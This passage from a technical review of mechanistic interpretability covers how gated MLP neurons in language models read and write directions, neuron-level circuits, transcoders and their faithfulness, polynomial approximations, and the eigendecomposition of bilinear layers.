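Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative, 75% of neurons are orthogonal-output neurons. The other 25% write in a direction close to one they read, and this share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of them are conditional enrichment neurons.

In all 12 models, conditional enrichment is the most common of the five input-related classes in the early-middle layers, and the median cosine between signal and output falls below zero at the end of the network. The few late neurons that write close to what they read are often depletion or proportional change neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related facts to a concept, such as Dublin to Ireland, and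 that the later ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They had not yet tested this by ablation.

The pattern differs from that of older models without gates. In GPT-2, neurons that write against what they read are mostly in the earlier layers. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained language models with standard GELU MLPs. They found that in the largest model, with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of the neurons write against the direction they respond to.

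Part of the contrast may come from the method of measurement. Oh and colleagues measure the direction in which a small change to the input would most raise a neuron's activation. In a standard neuron this is the input weight vector times a slope that is positive on average for nearly every neuron, so the weights alone give the sign. For a gated neuron, the product rule gives

s(ℓ·x) r + s′(ℓ·x) (r·x) ℓ

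where s′ is the slope of Swish. The coefficient of r is the gate itself. When the gate is negative, the neuron responds to r with the opposite sign, and a neuron that the weights mark as conditional enrichment weakly depletes its signal direction.

The six classes therefore describe neurons with open gates, and many gates are closed much of the time. Gerstner and Schütze also report a strong negative correlation between the signal-output cosine and how often the gate is positive, so neurons whose weights look more like enrichment tend to have open gates less often. This fits Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that closed gates write a small negative multiple of the signal back into the residual stream. Counting classes from the weights can't show how much enrichment takes place on ordinary text.

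### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers had assumed that single neurons were poor units for circuits, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a concept may be spread over many neurons. This is one reason they train sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues, of the research lab Transluce, tested the assumption on Llama 3.1 8B and argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers to represent the MLP.

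An analyst could take the units of an MLP layer from either of two vectors. The hidden vector s(Lx) ⊙ Rx holds the activations of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Multiplying it by D gives the layer's output, which has 4,096 entries. Earlier studies that compared "neurons" with autoencoder features used the output entries.

The test was subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, kept the units with the highest scores, and evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs. They used two measures. For faithfulness, they set all units outside the circuit to their average values and computed

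(score of the circuit alone − score with every unit ablated) / (score of the full model − score with every unit ablated)

If the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, 0 in the fully ablated model and 3.8 in the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. The other measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

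With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Switching to RelP removed that difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

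Neurons' advantage over MLP outputs also held when the researchers scored units without a contrasting sentence, and in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons need no extra training and, because they are the model's own units, leave no reconstruction error to explain.

The figure of 200 comes from ablating only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running and the circuit doesn't explain what they do. The connections are far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

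### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B a set of 50 questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Anthropic researchers had earlier used a cross-layer transcoder to find features for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

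For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers removed 12 neurons that were active in every dataset. They then used automatically written descriptions to pick 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups from Claude, although the models and units differ.

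The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4 and checking the model's answer. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, which suggests that these neurons carry the intermediate result and that a later step uses it.

Steering a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is stronger evidence than the grouping, because the researchers checked this neuron across the whole dataset but chose the 23 neurons by reading descriptions for one question.

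*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar effect in three smaller gated models. The experiment copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the full two-step question. This changed the answer to the intermediate result in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed an answer. The comparison favours the chosen neurons, since they were selected for lowering the score of the correct answer the most. Even so, it shows that a few neurons can be enough to change the answer to a two-step question.

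### Why neurons might be good units

Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better than MLP outputs because they form a privileged basis, meaning the architecture gives individual entries a special role. The entries of the residual stream have no such role. One could rotate its coordinates, adjust every matrix that reads or writes them, and get a model that computes the same function, so training has little reason to align a concept with one coordinate rather than a mixture of several.

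The hidden vector doesn't allow this, because Swish acts on each entry separately. In a gated layer, the multiplication also ties the computation to individual neurons. Take two neurons with gate readings a₁ and a₂ and signals b₁ and b₂, and ignore the activation function. They compute a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. If one mixes the readings before multiplying, the result is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

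and the last two terms were not in the original layer. The product would therefore favour the neuron basis even without Swish.

The argument is plausible, but the hundredfold difference doesn't prove it, because the two representations also differ in other ways. The hidden vector has 3.5 times as many entries, and its highest-scoring units are spread over the whole depth of the model, while those of the MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two layers. A more direct test would rotate the hidden vector at random before choosing units. This would keep its size and position but remove the special role of its entries.

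Arora and colleagues also speculate that gated MLPs let models store more features without losing sparsity. If so, gating would help circuit analysis. Testing this would require a comparison with ungated models, but Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2 both have gated MLPs.

### What the neuron circuits leave open

Subject-verb agreement and state capitals are narrow tasks with short, uniform prompts. Arora and colleagues also studied addition, antonyms in several languages, and inferences about the user. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

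Other behaviours may not depend on a few neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they write into its induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of the benefit the model gets from repeated text, and ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%. GPT-2 has no gates, so the difference could come from the model as well as from the task. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls it unsettled whether raw neurons are an adequate basis.

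Neurons can also substitute for one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons that together make a model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The paper ablates nearly all other neurons in the same layers and measures how far the predictions move from the original ones. The distance was 4.56 when none of the six were kept, 0.68 when one of them was kept, and 0.06 when all six were kept. Yet removing that one neuron from the full six barely changed the prediction. A correct list of important neurons can therefore be one of several that work.

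The largest limitation of the circuits for gated models is that they represent each neuron's gate and signal only by their product. Arora and colleagues describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron in layer 30, for example, is positive on the English "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. But each sign of the activation can come from two of the four combinations of gate and signal signs. The "again" neuron's activation is positive when gate and signal are both negative, which is easy to interpret, and also when both are positive, where no pattern is visible.

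Steering shows what the "say a capital" neuron's output does, but not whether "Texas" reaches the neuron through the gate, the signal or both. RelP can't be used to tell either, because its half rule always gives each factor half the credit. A researcher could find the route by patching the gate and the signal separately.

### What the shape of the gate contributes

In a SwiGLU layer the gate has no upper limit, because Swish is almost equal to its input for large positive numbers. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether language models need this open tail. They replaced Swish with the function

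c₀ tanh(z) sech(z)

which rises to a peak of c₀/2 at z = 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. A very large gate input therefore closes the gate again. They call the resulting layer MemGLU and set the constant c₀ so that the typical gate size at the start of training matched that of SwiGLU.

The researchers trained three pairs of models at each of two sizes, 9 and 30 million parameters. Each pair had one MemGLU model and one SwiGLU model, with the same starting weights and data order. MemGLU's prediction loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million, and the direction was the same in all three pairs at each size. At these sizes, a model can learn nearly as well without the open tail.

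Trained SwiGLU models nevertheless depend on it. Ge and colleagues suppressed large gate values in the finished models in three ways.

| Change to the trained SwiGLU model | Rise in loss, 9 million parameters | Rise in loss, 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cap large gate values | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Reduce them smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Remove them | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The larger model's original loss was 3.55, so a rise of 0.96 is severe. In that model, the gate input exceeded 0.88 in only 5% of cases, but these cases supplied 55% of the total squared activation. In the MemGLU model, the gate input exceeded 0.88 in 4% of cases, and these supplied 9% of the total.

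If this result holds in larger models, rare, wide-open gates deserve most of the attention when interpreting a SwiGLU model. The result also shows that two models can predict text almost equally well while using their gates very differently, so an account of the neurons in one may not apply to the other. Ablation showed only that these models had come to rely on an open tail, though on its own it could have suggested that language models need one.

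The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tail. Swish is nearly flat for negative inputs, while the MemGLU gate is as strong for negative inputs as for positive ones. A MemGLU neuron can therefore reverse its output at full strength through either factor. This extra freedom may explain some of its performance and could have made up for the loss of the tail.

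## Replacing a trained MLP with one that is easier to trace

A neuron circuit keeps the trained MLP, so every activation in it is still the product of a gate and a signal. Researchers can avoid that product by replacing the MLP with a different layer. They can train a transcoder to imitate the MLP, fit a polynomial to it, or continue training the whole model until its gates become linear. They then trace a circuit in the replacement, and that circuit explains the original model only if both compute their outputs in the same way.

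### How a transcoder removes the product

A transcoder has a single hidden layer of many features, few of which are active at once. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feature i reads the MLP's input x along an encoder vector eᵢ and writes along a decoder vector dᵢ:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

T(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + c

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, and bᵢ and c are biases. Training minimises

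‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

over a large sample of text. The first term penalises differences from the MLP's output, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance.

Now take an active feature i and a feature j in a later layer, both on the same token. Feature i adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and feature j takes a linear reading of the stream with eⱼ. The edge from i to j is therefore

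aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a fixed weight. If the weight is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 6 contributes 3. Edges between tokens also include attention weights, which the analyst freezes.

A path through the original gated MLP has no such fixed weight, because a gated neuron's response to a small change in its input depends on the neuron's gate, the gate's slope and the neuron's signal, which all vary with the prompt. The transcoder's edges avoid this problem because the transcoder replaces the MLP on the path.

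Like the MLP it replaces, a transcoder has an activation function. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed transcoders in parallel in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They argue that the transcoder's activation function interferes less with tracing because it acts on units that a person can interpret. An analyst can examine what each feature represents, whereas a path from one feature to another through the original MLP may cross thousands of neurons.

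The transcoder still has to reproduce the product's effect. If two inputs a and b are always 0 or 1 in the training text, the transcoder can use the feature ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals ab for those values. The feature's edges are additive. When a = b = 1, each input contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1. The interaction now comes from the ReLU's threshold, which the list of edges doesn't show. The feature is also wrong outside the training range. It gives 3 instead of 4 when a = b = 2, and 1 instead of 0 when a = 2 and b = 0.

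Fixed weights should allow an analyst to describe a circuit without choosing a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector in GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and similar surnames. Whole circuits are harder to read this way. A model has far more features than dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features overlap and produce nonzero weights between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these spurious weights a central obstacle to finding circuits that hold across prompts, and say that avoiding them was their main reason for tracing one prompt at a time. Most features are inactive on a single prompt, so most of the spurious weights have no effect.

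### Cross-layer transcoders and error terms

A cross-layer transcoder gives each feature a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. If aₖ is the vector of feature activations in layer k, the estimate of the MLP output in layer m is

ŷₘ = Σₖ≤ₘ Wₖ→ₘ aₖ

where Wₖ→ₘ holds the decoder vectors from layer k to layer m. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together, adding up their squared errors and a penalty on active features.

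The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is shorter circuits. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders replaced this path with features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen features that activated a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The shorter graph cannot show this interaction, so it misrepresents the mechanism if the interaction occurs in the original model.

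An analyst can replace every MLP output with the transcoder's estimate and run the result as a model. Errors then accumulate, because errors in earlier layers alter the inputs to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With it in place, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts, where the original model's confidence was at least 80%.

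Attribution graphs therefore use a corrected version. For each layer and token, the analyst computes

error = MLP output − transcoder's estimate

on the prompt under study, and adds that vector back as a constant. With attention and normalisation also frozen, the corrected model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. The agreement is no evidence for the transcoder, since the same correction would work for one with random weights.

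In the graph, each error is a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The outgoing edges show how much the missing part contributed to later features, but the error itself cannot be traced further back. The average normalised error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How closely transcoders fit gated models

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, none of which has gated MLPs. More recent results suggest that gating is not a serious obstacle to reconstruction. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports roughly the same results for GPT-2 and the gated Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the transcoders explained about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph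 traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors, was about 0.8. Completeness, the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from errors, was about 0.95.

A transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output accurately and still change the model's predictions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) removed a training term that helps the transcoders' outputs work with later layers. Reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions moved further from the original's, especially when transcoders replaced the final layers.

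Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar gap in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which all use gated MLPs. They compared transcoders with a simpler substitute that keeps the original neurons, sets all but the few dozen most active to zero, and corrects the output with a trained linear map. The transcoders reproduced MLP outputs more accurately, but the simpler substitute changed the model's predictions less. The comparison is biased towards the simpler substitute, because its linear map's training directly rewarded matching the model's predictions, while transcoder training usually rewards only accurate MLP outputs and few active features.

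Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single gated neurons, even though a feature reads one direction and a gated neuron reads two. When the gate is wide open, the neuron's activation is close to (ℓ·x)(r·x). If ℓ·x and r·x are similar in size, the activation's magnitude grows fastest along ℓ + r when it is positive and along ℓ − r when it is negative. A transcoder can therefore copy the neuron with two features, one for each sign.

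They counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the matching directions of the same neuron. The table shows results from about two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Copies as a share of all features | Copies as a share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
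| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Even a good copy loses the distinction between gate and signal. A SwiGLU neuron has an activation of 19.64 when its gate input is 4 and its signal is 5, but only 5.85 when its gate input is 1 and its signal is 8. A feature that reads ℓ + r receives 9 in both cases, so its activation is the same. Its incoming edges also don't show whether an earlier component opened the gate or supplied the signal.

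### The same outputs by a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by another route. The layer to be copied replaces each input entry with its absolute value, using two neurons per entry:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In each example, most entries are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data easily finds the two neurons for each entry.

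Olah then repeated one example, p, in the training data. The first three entries of p are 1 and the rest are 0. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p. The original layer has no such feature. The new feature lowers the training penalty because it handles p with one active feature instead of three. It forms only with both repeated data and pressure towards few active features, and is more likely to form as either increases.

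Suppose the new feature computes p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and is the only one active on p. The first three entries of its output are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input entry rises to 1.1, the original layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A circuit drawn from the transcoder would show each output depending on all three inputs.

The difference appears in the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that measures how much each output entry changes with each input entry. Olah added a training penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. This removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Computing whole Jacobians would take too much computation, so the penalty compares their effects on random vectors.

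Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same quantity in a trained gated model. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was only about 0.3. The transcoder features that copy neurons reached the same figure on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Olah warns against aiming for a perfect match, because neurons that represent several features at once add slopes that a good explanation should leave out. But in late layers, the cosine with the MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 higher for the most active original neurons than for the same number of active transcoder features. Using few units therefore does not fully explain the transcoder's low figure.

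The remaining features may still correspond to something real. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one type with a million features, about 22,000 reappeared in the second run, and nearly half of these were copies of neurons. They conclude that only the copies correspond reliably to parts of the MLP. Their results for another type, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, fit that conclusion less well. About 67,000 of its 262,000 features reappeared, though only 13,000 features were copies. Most features still changed between runs, and those that reappeared without being copies could reflect the training text rather than the model.

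For 1,500 frequent word pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the unit in Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair and checked the text on which it was most active. Transcoder features responded most strongly to the right pair in 75.6% of cases, and neurons in none. This difference could come from the main advantage of transcoders, which is that they separate concepts that neurons mix. But a frequent phrase resembles Olah's repeated example, so the transcoder may have learned it from the text rather than from the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure which explanation is right.

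### What intervention tests support

Defenders of transcoders treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the running model and measured the change in later features. The graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is high enough to make the graphs useful for choosing experiments.

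Predictions were less reliable across more layers. The researchers made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the disagreement grew with each further layer. The effects differed much more in size than in direction, and larger transcoders did worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors contributed, so part of the failure may come from the tracing method rather than the transcoders.

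Another defence is that a transcoder can't easily learn a mechanism the original model doesn't use, because, as Olah points out, it must predict the model's actual values at every layer after only one nonlinear step. This limit is looser for a cross-layer transcoder, because its early features can write directly to the output of a much later MLP. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They call the result preliminary, and a real feature spread over several layers could also produce this pattern.

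*Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a model whose MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, so learned features can be checked against them. Transcoder features matched these vectors 52.6% better, by average cosine similarity, than features from a sparse autoencoder trained only on the outputs. Learning the mapping from input to output, as a transcoder does, therefore helps recover the vectors, at least in a model whose neurons are already sparse.

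Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary gated model, to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons in three open transcoders. Removing the copies' contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, whereas removing features less closely aligned with the neurons had no strong effect. The transcoders had captured the mechanism, although the neurons alone would have been enough to find it.

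### Fitting a polynomial to the layer

A transcoder can memorise common examples because it learns from text. Belrose and Rigg (2025) avoid this in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* by using only the mean and covariance of the MLP's inputs. They assume the inputs are Gaussian, which adds the least structure beyond those two quantities, and calculate the linear or quadratic approximation to the MLP with the smallest mean squared error over that distribution. A quadratic fit has the same form as a bilinear layer with biases, so an analyst can study it through its interaction matrices.

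The calculation requires averages of the layer's output multiplied by its inputs. For a gated neuron, let g = ℓ·x be the gate input and u = r·x the signal. Both are linear readings of a Gaussian vector, so they are jointly Gaussian, and a result called Stein's lemma gives the average activation:

E[s(g) u] = E[u] E[s(g)] + Cov(g, u) E[s′(g)]

This replaces an average over two variables with averages over g alone. The linear fit also needs the average of the activation times an input entry xⱼ. Belrose and Rigg write u = α₁ + β₁g + ε₁ and xⱼ = α₂ + β₂g + ε₂, where the remainders ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of g. Multiplying out gives

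E[s(g) u xⱼ] = β₁β₂ E[s(g) g²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) E[s(g) g] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[s(g)]

Again only averages over g remain. The quadratic terms follow in the same way, with one more input entry in the product.

Suppose g and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best quadratic fit to a SwiGLU neuron is then approximately

(0.21 + 0.50g) u

The fit replaces the curved gate with a straight line and explains about 82% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Its accuracy depends strongly on the input:

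| Gate input | Signal | Neuron's activation | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 5 | 19.64 | 11.03 |
| −4 | 5 | −0.36 | −8.97 |

The fit is close for ordinary inputs and poor for extreme ones, which a Gaussian treats as very rare. This could be a serious weakness in language models. In one of the SwiGLU models that Ge, Yang and Nie trained, rare wide-open gates accounted for more than half of the total squared activation.

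Belrose and Rigg derived the formulas for gated units but did not test them on a trained gated model. Their experiments used a small ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Quadratic fits explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fits identified directions that the network relied on. Removing four of these directions from the images reduced its accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, reduced it to near chance.

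The amount of computation is another obstacle. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, counting squares. The general solution needs the covariance between every pair of these products, a matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead calculated a solution for the simplest Gaussian, where this matrix is diagonal, and improved it by training on artificial data that resembled MNIST. An MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 inputs, which gives about 8.4 million products. Higher-degree polynomials would need even more computation, so the method has no practical way to improve on a quadratic that fits a layer badly.

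### Training the activation function away

The third approach changes the model itself until its MLPs are exactly bilinear. Pearce and colleagues use a version of Swish with an adjustable constant β:

Swish_β(z) = z × sigmoid(βz)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary Swish of a SwiGLU layer. With β = 0, the sigmoid is always one half, so the function is z/2 and the layer is bilinear. Lowering β gradually during further training gives the other weights time to adapt.

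| β | Gate when z = 4 | Gate when z = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

They tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained the resulting bilinear model on another 280 million. For comparison, they gave the original model the same further training without changing β. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, its perplexity, a standard measure of uncertainty about the next token, was about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and the researchers had tried only one schedule on a single GPU.

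Pearce and colleagues object that transcoders depend on a dataset and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Converting an MLP also requires data, but the converted MLP's weights describe it exactly for every input, with no error term. Attention and normalisation remain nonlinear, so tracing the whole model still means accounting for them.

The exact description applies to the converted model, which may work differently from the original. A gate that was almost closed at −0.07 ends at −2 in the last column of the table, so for the same signal the neuron would contribute nearly 30 times as much, unless training changed its weights. Pearce and colleagues measured only the loss, which doesn't show whether the model kept its old circuits or learned new ones. Patching the same components before and after conversion would test this directly.

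## Taking apart a single bilinear layer

The weights of a bilinear layer describe its behaviour exactly, but they form three large matrices that are hard to interpret directly. In 2023 Sharkey showed how to rewrite them as weights on pairs of inputs, but ran no experiments. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, then trained image classifiers and language models with bilinear MLPs and checked whether the rewritten weights were interpretable. Their main tool expresses the layer's output in a chosen direction as a weighted sum of squares.

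### From three matrices to one tensor

Neuron m of the layer D(Lx ⊙ Rx) multiplies two readings of the input, ℓₘ·x and rₘ·x. Each reading is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so their product is a weighted sum of terms xᵢxⱼ. Adding up the neurons gives output entry k:

yₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₘ Dₖₘ Lₘᵢ Rₘⱼ

The numbers Bₖᵢⱼ form a third-order tensor, which is like a matrix but with three indices. Each number is the coefficient of the product of inputs i and j in output k. The tensor depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, and it reproduces the layer exactly.

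Sharkey calls a bilinear layer "additively pairwise nonlinear" because its output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. The output of a standard MLP can depend on many features at once in a way that no such sum can reproduce. For example, if three inputs are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Sharkey hoped that this would help with models that represent more features than anyone could list. A programmer can understand a program from its code without examining every possible run. An analyst might likewise understand how a layer builds its features from a smaller set of interactions, without listing every feature.

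The full tensor is much larger than the matrices it is computed from. In the six-layer language model that Pearce and colleagues studied, each MLP has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons, so its three matrices hold about 3.1 million numbers, while the tensor would hold about 134 million. In practice, an analyst picks one output direction and computes only the part of the tensor that affects it.

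### One output direction at a time

Let u be the chosen direction, such as the one that raises the score for a particular word, and let dₘ be neuron m's column of D. The layer's output along u is

u·y = Σₘ (u·dₘ)(ℓₘ·x)(rₘ·x) = xᵀMx, where M = Σₘ (u·dₘ) ℓₘrₘᵀ

The matrix M contains redundant information. It has one weight for x₁x₂ and another for x₂x₁, but these are the same number, so only the sum of the two weights matters. Formally, any square matrix splits into two parts:

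M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ)

In the second part, the weight for each pair (i, j) is the negative of the weight for (j, i), so their contributions cancel for every x. The first part, called the interaction matrix Q, is symmetric and produces the whole output.

Swapping ℓₘ and rₘ leaves Q unchanged, so the two factors of a bilinear neuron are interchangeable, and neither is specifically the gate or the signal. An attention score generally lacks this symmetry because the vectors on its two sides usually come from different tokens.

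A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and a full set of eigenvectors vᵢ, which have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Writing Q in terms of them gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes the square of the input's projection onto it, multiplied by a fixed weight, its eigenvalue. No term involves two different eigenvectors, so an analyst can study each one separately. For a layer with 512 inputs, this replaces 131,328 distinct pairwise weights with 512 squared terms. Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that many terms.

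### The product x₁x₂ by hand

Take a single neuron that computes x₁x₂. Its matrix M has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The symmetric version shares that weight between the two off-diagonal corners:

Q = [0, ½; ½, 0]

Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. Scaling both to length 1 and substituting them into the sum of squares gives

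x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows show an AND gate. One input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their positive and negative contributions cancel. Both inputs together add along the positive eigenvector and cancel along the negative one. An AND between two features therefore appears as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size, and the original features are the sum and the difference of the two eigenvectors.

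The last two rows show where the comparison with a gate fails. Two negative inputs produce the same output as two positive ones. This is not a problem for sparse autoencoder features, whose activations are normally zero or positive.

For any bilinear neuron, the eigenvalues that can differ from zero are

(ℓ·r ± ‖ℓ‖‖r‖)/2

If ℓ and r are at right angles, the two eigenvalues are equal and opposite, as they are for x₁x₂. Gerstner and Schütze found that ℓ and r are nearly at right angles in most neurons of the gated models they examined. If bilinear neurons are similar, most are close to an AND. But the interaction matrix for an output direction adds up many neurons, so its eigenvalues need not come in equal and opposite pairs.

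### Biases and layers without a chosen direction

A sum of squares gives the same result for x and −x, so a bilinear layer without biases cannot tell them apart. It also has no way to represent the effect of a single feature as a straight line. Biases b and c solve both problems:

(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = Lx ⊙ Rx + (c ⊙ Lx + b ⊙ Rx) + b ⊙ c

The first term contains the pairwise interactions, the bracket is linear in x, and the last term is constant. To keep all three terms in one matrix, the analyst adds an extra input that always equals 1. An interaction between a feature and this constant input is a linear effect, and the constant input's interaction with itself is a fixed offset. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance.

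The eigenvectors also depend on which output direction the analyst picks. If no meaningful direction is available, the analyst can derive one from the weights by rearranging the tensor into a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and applying singular value decomposition. Each resulting component has an output direction, an interaction matrix and a singular value that measures the component's size. The interaction matrix can then be split into eigenvectors as before.

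In a digit classifier, the largest piece separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal one, especially 5. The second largest depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much easier to interpret than the ten digits themselves, but they expect the method to be more useful for models with many outputs. The size of a piece doesn't show how much it matters in use because, as Sharkey points out, the directions in which a layer's output is largest depend on its typical inputs as well as its weights.

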